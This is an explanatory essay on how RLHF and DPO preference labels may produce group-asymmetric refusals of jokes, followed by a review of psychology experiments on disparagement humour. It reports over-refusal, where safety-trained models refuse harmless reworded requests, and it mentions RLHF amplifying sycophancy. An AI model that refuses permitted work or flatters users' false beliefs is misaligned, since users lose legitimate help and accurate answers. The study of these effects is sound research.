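# Do Human Preference Labels Teach AI Models Which Groups May Be Mocked?

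## How a human preference label becomes a refusal

Chatbots refuse some requests, commonly those for jokes about social groups. The same chatbot will often write a joke about one group but refuse to write it about another. This behaviour comes partly from human judgments. Companies pay raters to compare pairs of answers and mark the better or less harmful one, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those the raters picked. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A rater may have a view about which groups are powerful and which are easy to hurt, and the labels may carry that view into the model.

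*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pattern with two requests that are identical except that the races are swapped. Each asks for a joke for a satirical Twitter thread in which a person of one race attacks a person of another for being stupid. When the speaker was Asian and the target White, the reply was a pun about a White man who stares at a can of orange juice for hours because of the word "concentrate" on the label. When the speaker was White and the target Asian, the reply was a one-sentence apology.

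Refusal here means any answer that declines all or part of the request, or answers a milder one instead. Kim and colleagues distinguish a flat no, a suggestion to try another kind of humour, an acknowledged substitute joke, and an unacknowledged one. The last kind is easy to miss because the user still gets a joke.

A group asymmetry is a difference in treatment that appears when the only change to a request is the group it names or a swap of two groups' roles. Kim and colleagues measure it as the absolute difference between the refusal rates when group A jokes about group B and when B jokes about A. Their orange-juice pair swaps speaker and target together, so on its own it cannot show which change caused the difference. They therefore also tested requests that name a target but no speaker. An asymmetry is not necessarily a fault, though most fairness tests treat it as one. In *Fairness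 through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They argue that some differences in treatment are desirable.

### From two answers to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its account on the same parts as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The developer starts with a language model already trained to predict text and follow instructions, gives it a prompt, has it generate two answers and shows both to a rater, who picks one.

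A rater's criteria depend on the instructions, which can be minimal. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audits the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a large public collection of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. For the harmlessness part, raters first tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful. They then marked the more harmful of two answers, with no definition of harm and no other factor to consider. For the audit, researchers read about 4,200 of the conversations that had won these comparisons. The model properly declined or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% it failed to answer, producing gibberish or repeating the question, and in 43.7% the winning answer was harmful but the alternative was worse. The "harmless" label in this data therefore marks the less harmful of two answers, which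 is seldom a good refusal.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

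A preference label records only which of two answers a rater chose, not why, so the reward model fits whatever features of the text separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if working conditions push raters' judgments systematically in one direction, the learned reward will reflect that push as well as the quality of the answers. Raters' views about social groups could affect the reward in the same way.

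A reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models tended to favour words like "freedom" and the Gemma-based ones words like "love". The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical. So if a reward model favours refusal for one group, the labels need not be the cause. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), it remains unclear to what extent reward models capture socially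 desirable preferences at all.

In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards high scores. With no other constraint, the chatbot would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight usually written β. In the best solution to this trade-off, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to the original model and the less the reward affects it.

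Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular short cut, needs no separate reward model. The expression just given defines the best chatbot for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given chatbot would be best: β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The probability of every label can then be written in terms of the chatbot itself, and training can maximise it directly. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes both methods as preference fine-tuning. For the question of group asymmetry they are nearly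 interchangeable, because DPO has the same optimum and uses the same labels.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for an insulting joke and the chatbot has only two possible answers, the joke and a refusal. Raters prefer the refusal in 80% of comparisons when the joke is about group A and in 55% when it is about group B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the refusal's reward is then higher than the joke's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for group A and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for group B.

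Suppose the original model refuses half the time for both groups, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(gap/β). For group A, the odds become e^2.77, or about 16 to 1, which is a refusal rate of 94%. For group B, they become about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The trained model's refusal rates for the two groups differ by 34 percentage points, compared with 25 in the raters' preferences.

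The widening depends on β, as the same sum shows for other values:

| Penalty weight β | Refusals, group A | Refusals, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 53% | 14 points |
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% | 12 points |

The last row uses β = 0.1, the value Chehbouni and colleagues used when they trained models on the Anthropic data with DPO, following Rafailov and colleagues. At that setting the asymmetry shrinks, but only because the refusal rate for jokes about group A has almost no room left to rise, while the rate for group B is still climbing. The chatbot now refuses 88% of the jokes about group B, even though raters were almost evenly split on them. The size of the asymmetry in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of how partial its raters were.

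*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through the general two-answer case. The chatbot is guaranteed to reproduce the raters' proportions only when β is 1 and the original model is indifferent between the answers. The second condition is the shakier assumption in this kind of arithmetic. For random pairs of answers drawn from Llama-2-7B, the original model's preference between the two tended to be near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out.

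If the original model refuses jokes about one group more often than jokes about another, training can widen that gap even when raters treat both groups the same. Suppose raters prefer the refusal in 55% of comparisons for each group, but the original model refuses 50% of jokes about group A and 10% of jokes about group B. With β at 0.5, training raises those rates to 60% and 14%, so the gap grows from 40 percentage points to 46.

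Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or lacks. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average e^(r/β) than answers that lack it. When training is light, this means a higher average reward. Training can amplify the behaviour only a little if the original model almost never or almost always shows it. Otherwise, a modest tilt in the comparisons is enough to make the behaviour more common, even if nobody intends it.

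Human preference labels are one of several influences on what a model refuses. Pretraining text determines how likely the model is to give each response before preference training, and it gives the reward model its first associations. Developers also write rules for raters and for the models themselves, and these can single out certain groups for protection. In AI-generated feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and labels the response pairs according to a written rubric, so human judgment enters mainly through the rubric's wording.

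### Three explanations for the difference

If the labels do favour refusal more for one group than for another, raters may be judging by power. Comedians distinguish punching up, which means mocking people with more power than the speaker, from punching down, which means mocking people with less. A rater who accepts only punching up will reject the White speaker's joke about an Asian target and accept the reverse. Kim and colleagues interpret their results similarly, concluding that models encode hierarchies of social privilege. But they tested finished models, not raters, and a finished model reflects all the influences described above.

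Raters may instead be judging by expected harm, which can differ between groups even when the words are the same. Wang and colleagues give the example of calling someone a terrorist, which may do more harm to a Muslim person than to a girl. The difference comes from the stereotype that the insult feeds, not from power, since neither person belongs to an obviously dominant group. If raters judge this way, refusals should depend heavily on the joke's content. A joke about terrorism would draw more refusals when it is about Muslims than when it is about atheists, but a joke about bad parking might not. The label follows perceived vulnerability, which is how easily the rater believes a group can be harmed, even if the rater is wrong.

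The remaining possibility is that the model learns to link certain group names with refusal because they turn up often in harmful text, without making any judgment about the groups. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show this mechanism with ordinary wording. They took harmful requests from a safety-training set and made them harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary helpful examples lowered the rate only to 71%, and the model still refused 45% of loose paraphrases of the cleaned-up requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a reason: the model treats toxic prompts and merely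 toxic-looking ones as similar, and standard safety training doesn't change that.

Neither experiment isolated group names. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, come closer. They had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last among roughly 128,000 entries, just above a code fragment. A Gemma-based model scored "blacks" about the same as "killers". It is hard to see a rule about punching down in these scores, because the prompt didn't involve a joke. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the answers raters rejected. They did not trace the scores to the training data, but the Anthropic dataset has an imbalance consistent with their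 suspicion. Chehbouni and colleagues found "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the prompts of its harmlessness part, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpful part.

A simple association between a group's name and refusal cannot explain the orange-juice pair, because both requests name the same two groups. The model would have to associate refusal with a pattern, an attack on an Asian person, and language models can learn such patterns. Harmless requests are a better test. If the name alone triggers refusal, a model should also refuse affectionate jokes or plain questions about the group, which a rater thinking about power or harm would not object to. Power and harm are harder to separate, since groups with little power are often the ones an insult can hurt most. Separating them requires cases where the two diverge, such as a wealthy minority that faces violence or a poor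 man from the dominant majority.

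## Experiments on whether jokes about a group lead to discrimination against it

A rater who rejects a joke because it could hurt the group it mocks assumes that hearing such jokes makes some people treat the group worse. Psychologists have tested this assumption with disparagement humour, which amuses by belittling a group or its members. Most of the jokes were about women. The experiments measure what listeners tolerate or do after hearing a joke, not how offensive people find it.

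Early experiments found little evidence of harm. James Olson and colleagues had people read or hear jokes disparaging men or lawyers, serious remarks disparaging the same groups, or neutral jokes. They then measured participants' stereotypes of the two groups and attitudes towards them. Across three experiments, only one of 83 analyses showed a significant effect of the disparaging jokes, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. In 2001 the psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues found that sexist jokes did not worsen men's stereotypes of women either, even among men who were already hostile to women.

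Telling jokes about a group may affect people differently from hearing them. In two other studies, people who recited jokes about lawyers or Newfoundlanders had a lower opinion of the group afterward. But reciting any disparaging remark might have this effect, since people tend to adjust their attitudes to match what they have just said.

Ford and Ferguson (2004) reviewed this work in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* and proposed that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. Under their explanation, prejudiced norm theory, hearing a joke leaves a listener's opinion of the group largely unchanged but can change how much discrimination the listener will tolerate.

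### How a joke could release prejudice

According to the theory, people who usually hide their prejudice tend to do so because others would disapprove, not because they think prejudice is wrong, so they depend on cues about what the people around them will accept. A joke about a group provides such a cue. The teller invites everyone present to stop thinking critically for a moment, and a listener who goes along with the joke tacitly agrees that contempt for the group need not be taken seriously here. The listener then assumes that the others present would also tolerate discrimination, and becomes more tolerant of it. Less prejudiced listeners object to prejudice themselves, so they are more likely to reject the joke and less likely to take their standards from the people around them. In an article for The Conversation, Ford compared social norms to a rubber band around acceptable behaviour,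 which sexist humour stretches to include behaviour that used to fall outside.

Ford had tested parts of this in 2000. Participants read sexist jokes, serious statements of the same sentiments, or neutral jokes. In one sexist joke, a woman trapped in a lift asks a man to make her feel like a woman before she dies, so he takes off his clothes and tells her to fold them. The serious version was a remark that women belong at home doing the laundry. Other people had rated the sexist jokes and the statements as equally sexist. Participants then read about a male supervisor who patronised a new female employee. Only those high in hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, judged the supervisor more leniently after the sexist jokes than after the statements or the neutral jokes.

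Two variations fit the theory. The effect disappeared when Ford told participants to concentrate on the message of the jokes. It also disappeared when men told the jokes, but not when women or people of unstated sex told them. Ford and Ferguson suggest that listeners suspect malice when an outsider mocks a group, and so take the joke seriously. If so, two common excuses for a joke, that the teller belongs to the target group and that it was only a joke, are poor guides to its effects. In these experiments, prejudiced listeners became more tolerant of sexism when women told the jokes, but not when they heard a serious statement of the same contempt.

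The evidence for the whole chain of steps is weaker. Ford and Ferguson tested it on roughly 25 men high in hostile sexism. The men took the jokes less seriously than the statements, and those who thought others would tolerate the supervisor's behaviour expected to feel less guilt if they had behaved that way themselves. The link between taking the material lightly and believing that others would be tolerant fell just short of statistical significance. Ford and Ferguson called the analysis preliminary.

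### Which groups should be vulnerable

As described so far, the theory applies to any group that some listeners dislike. In *Not All Groups Are Equal* (2014), Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues narrowed it using the normative window model, developed by the psychologist Christian Crandall and others. The model sorts groups by how far a society accepts prejudice against them and how far its members agree. Nearly everyone accepts hostility towards terrorists and racists but thinks it is wrong towards nurses or firefighters. Groups such as women, Muslims and gay people fall between these extremes. The official norm condemns prejudice against them, but many people are still prejudiced and the norm is not secure.

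Jokes should increase discrimination only against groups in this contested middle set. People already express their dislike of terrorists freely, so they aren't holding back any that a joke could release. The norm protecting nurses is too strong for a joke to weaken, although the researchers did not test any group of that kind.

A group's place in the window can change. Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues argued that gay Americans had moved from the openly despised end into the middle, and cited Gallup polls in which the share of respondents calling homosexuality morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 56% in 2011. Their evidence on Muslims was mixed. About half of Americans viewed Muslims favourably in 2003, but the share who thought Islam encourages violence rose from 14% to 33% between 2002 and 2006. These placements apply to the United States in those years and may not hold elsewhere or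 later.

### Muslims, terrorists, gay people and racists

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 101 non-Muslim US residents online. Participants rated how much dislike, fear, disgust and similar emotions they felt towards Muslims. Then, in what they took to be a separate study, they imagined working on the sales staff of a clothing shop where colleagues were swapping jokes. One group read two jokes about Muslims mixed in with three neutral ones, another read serious remarks expressing the same sentiments, and the rest read only neutral jokes. Next they read that the manager had told a new employee, Afiyah, that she could not serve customers in a burqa and should dress more like an American. Participants rated how critical, ashamed and disappointed they would feel if they had treated her that way.

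After the anti-Muslim jokes, prejudice strongly predicted how bad participants expected to feel. The standardised slope was −0.63, meaning that participants one standard deviation higher in prejudice expected to feel about 0.63 standard deviations less bad on average. The slope was −0.17 after the serious remarks and −0.07 after the neutral jokes, and neither differed significantly from zero. The slope after the anti-Muslim jokes also differed significantly from each of the other two, a comparison needed to test the theory.

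The results for the supposed mechanism were less clear. Prejudiced participants expected others in the shop to be more tolerant of the manager after the anti-Muslim jokes (a slope of 0.49) than after the remarks (0.18) or the neutral jokes (0.12), but the differences between these slopes were not significant. Within the joke group, perceived tolerance statistically accounted for part of the link between prejudice and lack of guilt. This is weak evidence of cause because the researchers did not vary perceived tolerance separately. People who felt little guilt may have assumed that others would feel the same.

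The second experiment added terrorists, a group it is socially acceptable to hate. Its 205 participants read jokes about Muslims, jokes about terrorists or neutral jokes, and then played a prison warden. Half were in charge of young men from a Muslim community in Philadelphia, and the other half were in charge of young men from a local terrorist organisation. In both versions, most of the men were in prison for theft or vandalism, and none for assault. Participants used sliders to set how much access the prisoners should have to ten things, including drinking water, showers, fresh food, books and family visits.

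In the third experiment, 162 White heterosexual students at Western Carolina University read jokes about gay men, jokes about racists or neutral jokes. The researchers then told them that the university needed to cut $21,600 from four student organisations and would consider their recommendations, so the students believed their choices would count. For half the students, one of the four was a gay and lesbian association, and for the other half it was the Southern Heritage Student Association, described as committed to the advancement of White people.

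The table gives the slope relating prejudice against a group to treatment of that group in these two experiments. For prisoners, a negative slope means more prejudiced participants granted less access. For student groups, a positive slope means more prejudiced participants made larger cuts.

| Group at risk | After jokes about that group | After jokes about the comparison group | After neutral jokes |
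|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim prisoners | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| Terrorist prisoners | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Gay student group | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Racist student group | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Jokes about Muslims and gay men strengthened the link between prejudice against these groups and discrimination against them. Prejudice against terrorists and racists did not significantly predict how people treated them after any kind of joke. Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues concluded that a joke disparaging terrorists or racists is "just a joke".

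Their second experiment fits poorly with that conclusion. Jokes about terrorists made prejudiced participants harsher towards Muslim prisoners, almost as much as jokes about Muslims did. The researchers attributed this to the stereotype that links Muslims with terrorism. A rater who approved a joke about terrorists because they think terrorists deserve no protection could therefore still be approving something that harms Muslims.

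The null results are also uncertain. Participants' hostility towards terrorists averaged 7.92 on a nine-point scale and varied little, and such small differences can't predict much about how people treat a group. The researchers chose racists for the third experiment partly to avoid this problem, and opinions of racists did vary, with an average near the middle of the scale. But the slope for the racist student group after jokes about racists was 0.30, half the slope for the gay group after jokes about gay men. With only about 27 students in each condition, the 0.30 slope could easily be either a real effect or noise.

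The jokes tied participants' decisions more closely to the prejudice they already had. On average, the type of joke had no significant effect on how much participants discriminated in the second and third experiments. In their review of the field, *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015) likewise conclude that hearing such humour releases existing prejudice but does not create it. If so, the harm from a joke depends heavily on who reads it, which a rater looking at a chatbot's answer usually can't know.

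### Gay men and politicians in Chile

Two studies in Santiago, Chile, tested the same idea using politicians, a group with obvious power, as the comparison. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019), in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, first asked residents how acceptable prejudice against various groups was, instead of inferring it from opinion polls. The residents placed prejudice against gay men in the middle range, where acceptability is disputed, and considered prejudice against politicians completely acceptable.

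In the second study, participants read disparaging jokes, serious disparaging comments or nothing disparaging. Those who read jokes about gay men rated prejudice against gay men as more acceptable than the other participants did. Jokes about politicians did not make prejudice against politicians seem more acceptable. The jokes about gay men also made prejudice seem more acceptable against other contested groups that the jokes never mentioned. This spillover was wider than the one from terrorists to Muslims because it did not depend on an obvious stereotype linking the groups.

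The Chilean result extends the theory to another country, but Ford was an author of both papers, so it is not an independent check. The outcome is also milder, because participants only judged how acceptable prejudice was and did not have to treat anybody badly. The theory predicts that jokes about politicians will barely raise these ratings, but the scale's upper limit could produce the same result if people already consider prejudice against politicians completely acceptable.

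### The failed replications

In *Why did the woman cross the road?*, Thomae and Viki (2013) reported that men high in hostile sexism rated themselves as more likely to behave like the man in date-rape scenarios if they had first read mostly sexist jokes rather than mostly neutral ones. Researchers call this measure rape proclivity. Other researchers took the finding as support for prejudiced norm theory.

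In *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023) repeated the second of the 2013 studies twice. They registered their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance. The original study had 107 participants, while the replications had 268 and 262, which gave each an 88% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. The first replication used the original jokes and the second used newer ones.

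The original study found that sexist jokes strengthened the link between hostile sexism and rape proclivity. Neither replication found this effect. In both, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and in the first it was statistically significant. McLatchie and Thomae summarised the evidence with a Bayes factor, which divides the probability of the data if the effect exists by their probability if it doesn't. For all three studies combined it was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times more probable if there was no effect. For the replications alone it was 0.02.

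The replications have weaknesses too. They had no attention checks, although removing participants who typed irrelevant text when invited to write a joke barely changed the results. More seriously, participants rated even the control jokes as moderately sexist, at 3.63 and 3.10 on a seven-point scale, whereas the original participants saw hardly any sexism in theirs. This narrowed the contrast between the two conditions and may explain why the replications failed. But it does little to justify continued belief in the original finding, which rested on a small sample and a p-value of 0.05.

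The replications discredit the claim that reading a few sexist jokes makes men who are hostile to women more willing to contemplate rape, and so remove a result that had supported prejudiced norm theory. They did not retest whether such jokes make people more tolerant of a patronising supervisor, or compare contested groups with openly despised ones. McLatchie and Thomae themselves say that the processes in the theory may still operate. Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues had already suggested that a joke might loosen norms only slightly, enough to permit mild discrimination such as a budget cut. If so, a joke would not loosen them nearly enough to permit rape.

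Under that defence, the theory predicts small effects, which require large samples to detect. The experiments on Muslims, terrorists, gay people and racists had between 27 and 34 participants per condition on average. The crucial result in the third had a p-value of 0.05, right at the conventional threshold, as in the study that failed to replicate. The three experiments are reasonable grounds for suspecting that jokes about contested groups do harm, but they do not establish how much.

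### Effects on the people a joke is about

In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) used professional stand-up instead of written jokes. They randomly assigned 384 people (154 women and 230 men) to watch one of two clips by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik, each a little over a minute long. One clip included a joke in which Jeselnik refuses to believe a girlfriend's account of being raped. The other was about babies on aeroplanes. Viewers found the clips about equally funny and equally inappropriate, but rated the first as much more sexist.

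The researchers then measured benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. Scores were practically the same after both clips. This counts against the idea that a short sexist comedy clip makes audiences in general endorse more sexist views. It matters less for prejudiced norm theory, which is about what already prejudiced people will tolerate. Weber and colleagues did not measure hostile sexism, which in the earlier experiments had determined who responded to the jokes. They say their results are not strong evidence for or against the theory.

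They did find a hint of another kind of harm, to the people the jokes are about. After the sexist clip, women reported less interest than men in taking a leadership role in an imaginary task. There was no such difference after the other clip. The effect was small, it came from a single question, and the direct comparison between women who saw the two clips just missed significance (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, it matters for raters because a joke could discourage a woman who reads it alone, without any prejudiced listener.

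### Contested is not the same as powerless

Ford writes in The Conversation that the effect depends on a group's position in society. In the theory, position means how settled the norm about the group is, rather than the group's rank. The two are often related, and Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues don't clearly separate them when they describe groups in the contested middle as socially disadvantaged. But a group can have low rank and a settled norm. Prisoners have very little power, and the same researchers remark that people readily see them as deserving harsh treatment. If contempt for prisoners is widely accepted, the theory predicts that jokes about them will release little further prejudice, though a rule against punching down would still forbid those jokes.

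Attitudes towards gay people are another example. According to the researchers, Americans once regarded prejudice against gay people as justified, and that norm became contested only as gay people gained acceptance. The theory therefore implies that jokes about gay people released less prejudice in the earlier period, when gay people had less power, because people already expressed it openly. A rater who judges by power and a rater who follows this theory would agree about jokes on Muslims in 2014, but for different reasons.

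The experiments also don't show that jokes about dominant groups are harmless. Terrorists and racists are not dominant groups in the way that men or White people are, and the researchers picked them because people despise them for what they do or believe. Politicians have power, but people also feel free to scorn their job. The closest test involving White people used the Southern Heritage association, but the jokes mocked racists, not White people as such. If Americans disagree about whether contempt for White people or for men is acceptable, the normative window would place those groups in the contested middle, where the theory predicts that jokes do harm. Olson's null results for jokes about men don't show that such jokes are harmless, because those experiments measured stereotypes and attitudes, and jokes about women didn't change men's stereotypes of women either.

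## Experiments on how people judge jokes about high- and low-status groups

Few raters will know what psychologists have found about the effects of jokes, so most have to rely on their impressions of how nasty a joke is, whom it mocks and how badly it could hurt them. Other experiments have measured such impressions, mostly among students and paid online participants. These people rated jokes told by humans instead of choosing between two chatbot answers, as preference raters do.

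### Punching down and the reputation of the teller

Betz and DiDonato (2024), in *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust*, ran two experiments in which a joke punched either down or up. The first used a sexist joke and had 161 participants. The second used a joke about a boss and an employee and had 331. Participants gave their impressions of the joke and its teller, and imagined playing a trust game with the teller for money. In the usual version of this game, one player hands over some money, the other receives a larger sum, and then decides how much to give back. The amount the first player hands over measures trust.

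In both experiments, tellers who punched down seemed less competent, lower in status and less trustworthy than those who punched up, and their jokes seemed less friendly. But punching down seemed particularly aggressive only when the joke was sexist. Betz and DiDonato suggest that people expect more aggression in jokes about gender.

This difference matters because developers ask raters which answer is more harmful, not what they think of the teller. The workplace joke tests power more cleanly, since a boss outranks an employee by job alone. People thought less of a teller who punched down at work, but they did not find the joke especially aggressive. A general dislike of punching down may therefore be too weak to make a joke look harmful without something else, such as a history of hostility towards the target group. Chatbots also have no obvious rank, so a rater who wants to apply a rule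 against punching down has to treat someone else as the teller, perhaps the user or a speaker named in the request.

### Belief that society is fair

People also differ in how much they object to jokes about low-status groups. Baltiansky, Craig and Jost (2021), in *At whose expense?*, linked this to system justification, the tendency to defend the existing social order as fair. They analysed answers from 179 US adults who were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and who passed attention checks. Participants listened to 37 recordings of stand-up comedians joking about social groups, each shown with an unfamiliar face from the comedian's own group so that fame would not affect the ratings. They rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 9 and picked its target from a list of 20 groups. Afterwards they responded to eight statements about whether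 American society is fair. Those who thought it fair tended to be conservative (a correlation of 0.50).

On average, participants found jokes about low-status groups less funny than jokes about high-status groups (3.92 against 4.66). The more they believed that society is fair, the funnier they found the jokes about low-status groups. The researchers also predicted that critics of society would be more amused by jokes about high-status groups, but the trend in that direction was not statistically significant. Baltiansky and colleagues cite a similar result from Gordon Hodson and others. In that study, Americans and Canadians who favoured group dominance were more amused by jokes about Mexicans, but those who opposed it were no more amused by jokes about Americans or Canadians.

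By a rough estimate from the published averages and slopes, participants one standard deviation below average in their belief that society is fair rated jokes about low-status groups a little over one point less funny than jokes about high-status groups. For participants one standard deviation above average, the estimated gap was about a third of a point. So people who thought society was fair distinguished less between the two kinds of target, but they did not generally prefer jokes about low-status groups.

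The overall gap of 0.74 points is hard to interpret because the two sets contained different jokes, and the jokes about rich or White people may have been better. Comparisons between participants don't have this problem, since everyone heard the same recordings. But the researchers chose the cut-off for sorting the jokes only after seeing the responses. Purser and Harper published a critique of the study in 2023, and Baltiansky and colleagues replied.

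Participants disagreed about the target of nearly a third of the jokes. In one routine, Dave Chappelle admires how well people get along in San Francisco, then explains that the city has put its Black residents across the bridge in Oakland. Listeners may disagree about whether the joke targets Black people or segregation. Two raters who agree on which groups deserve protection could therefore label such a joke differently.

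The study also did not measure perceived harm, and amusement is only an indirect guide to it. Baltiansky and colleagues rely on benign violation theory, which holds that people laugh when something breaks a norm but still seems harmless. Under this theory, people who think society is unfair may laugh less at a joke about poor people because they see more harm in it. They may also just find the joke stale. Buie, Ford and colleagues likewise concluded in *Where's your sense of humor?* (2022) that political identity changes how people evaluate disparagement humour.

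### Perceived vulnerability and politics

The psychologist Kurt Gray and others argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as someone harming a vulnerable victim. If they are right, people who agree that harm is wrong can still disagree about an insult because they differ over how easily its target can be hurt. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, use this idea in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) to explain moral disagreement between the American left and right.

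An earlier version of the paper, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues' *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, describes the measure in detail. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how far they consider a target especially vulnerable to harm, mistreatment and victimisation, and the target's score is the average of the three ratings. The questions include the word "especially" because almost everyone agrees that any human being can be hurt. In a pilot with 139 people, an orphan girl, a child with Down's syndrome and a newborn puppy averaged 4.02, while a chief executive, a professional wrestler and an accountant averaged 2.12.

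The researchers then used the measure on groups that feature in political arguments. The marginalised targets were undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people, and the powerful ones were authorities, state troopers and corporate leaders. The table shows the average scores and their correlations with conservatism in two US samples.

| Sample | Marginalised targets: average | Powerful targets: average | Marginalised: correlation with conservatism | Powerful: correlation with conservatism |
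|---|---|---|---|---|
| 932 online participants | 3.87 | 2.45 | −0.47 | 0.29 |
| 1,832 religious Americans | 3.64 | 2.72 | −0.41 | 0.15 |

The more conservative participants were, the less vulnerable they thought the marginalised groups and the more vulnerable they thought the powerful ones. In the first sample, political orientation accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores for the marginalised groups and about 8% for the powerful ones. These are large effects for this kind of research, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

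Conservatives nevertheless ranked the groups in the same order as liberals. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Womick called this perhaps the most interesting finding. Both the far right and the far left saw transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. But the far right placed the two pairs closer together on the scale than the far left, which put them near opposite ends. Similarly, people who believe society is fair distinguished less between low- and high-status targets when they rated the jokes.

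The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Who Counts as a Victim?*, takes the pattern to mean that liberals think of victimhood in terms of groups and conservatives in terms of individuals. One reader replied that conservatives might simply disagree more among themselves about which groups are victims. Average scores can't settle this, because either explanation could produce a small average gap between groups. The difference matters for labels because raters who ignore groups would label consistently, while raters who each favour different groups would produce noisy labels that average out.

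The choice of targets also limits what the study shows about jokes. The list had no entries for men, women, Black people or White people, and its powerful targets held their power through their jobs. Someone who thinks a corporate leader is nearly invulnerable may not think the same of an unemployed White man.

Womick and colleagues gave 400 people scenarios such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple, or students burning an American flag. People who saw the victim as more vulnerable judged the act more immoral, even with political orientation held constant. The standardised slopes were 0.51 for the scenarios chosen to offend liberals and 0.41 for those chosen to offend conservatives. For both sets, adding perceived vulnerability to political orientation as a predictor explained roughly a tenth more of the variation in judgments.

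These are correlations, and someone who already thinks an act is wrong may describe its victim as vulnerable for that reason. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 506 people read about a chief executive hurrying past a homeless man who asks for money. Participants who first wrote about ways the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less wrong than those who wrote nothing (3.85 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Those who wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability judged the refusal no more harshly than those who wrote nothing (4.38). Writing about him hadn't made him seem significantly more vulnerable, probably because people already thought homeless people were highly vulnerable.

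So the experiment shows that people excuse someone who seems vulnerable. A rater who protects the target of a joke would be making the reverse judgment, that an act is worse when its victim seems more vulnerable. The theory predicts this and the correlations fit it, but the experiment did not test it.

### The judge's own power and group

A person's own position also affects how offensive a joke seems. In *The impact of social power on the evaluation of offensive jokes*, Knegtmans, van Dijk and colleagues (2018) asked 89 Dutch students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or a time when someone had power over them. The students then rated 21 jokes about disability, ethnicity or gender on seven-point scales. Those who recalled having power found the jokes less inappropriate (3.59 against 4.34), less offensive (3.35 against 4.08) and funnier (3.38 against 2.92).

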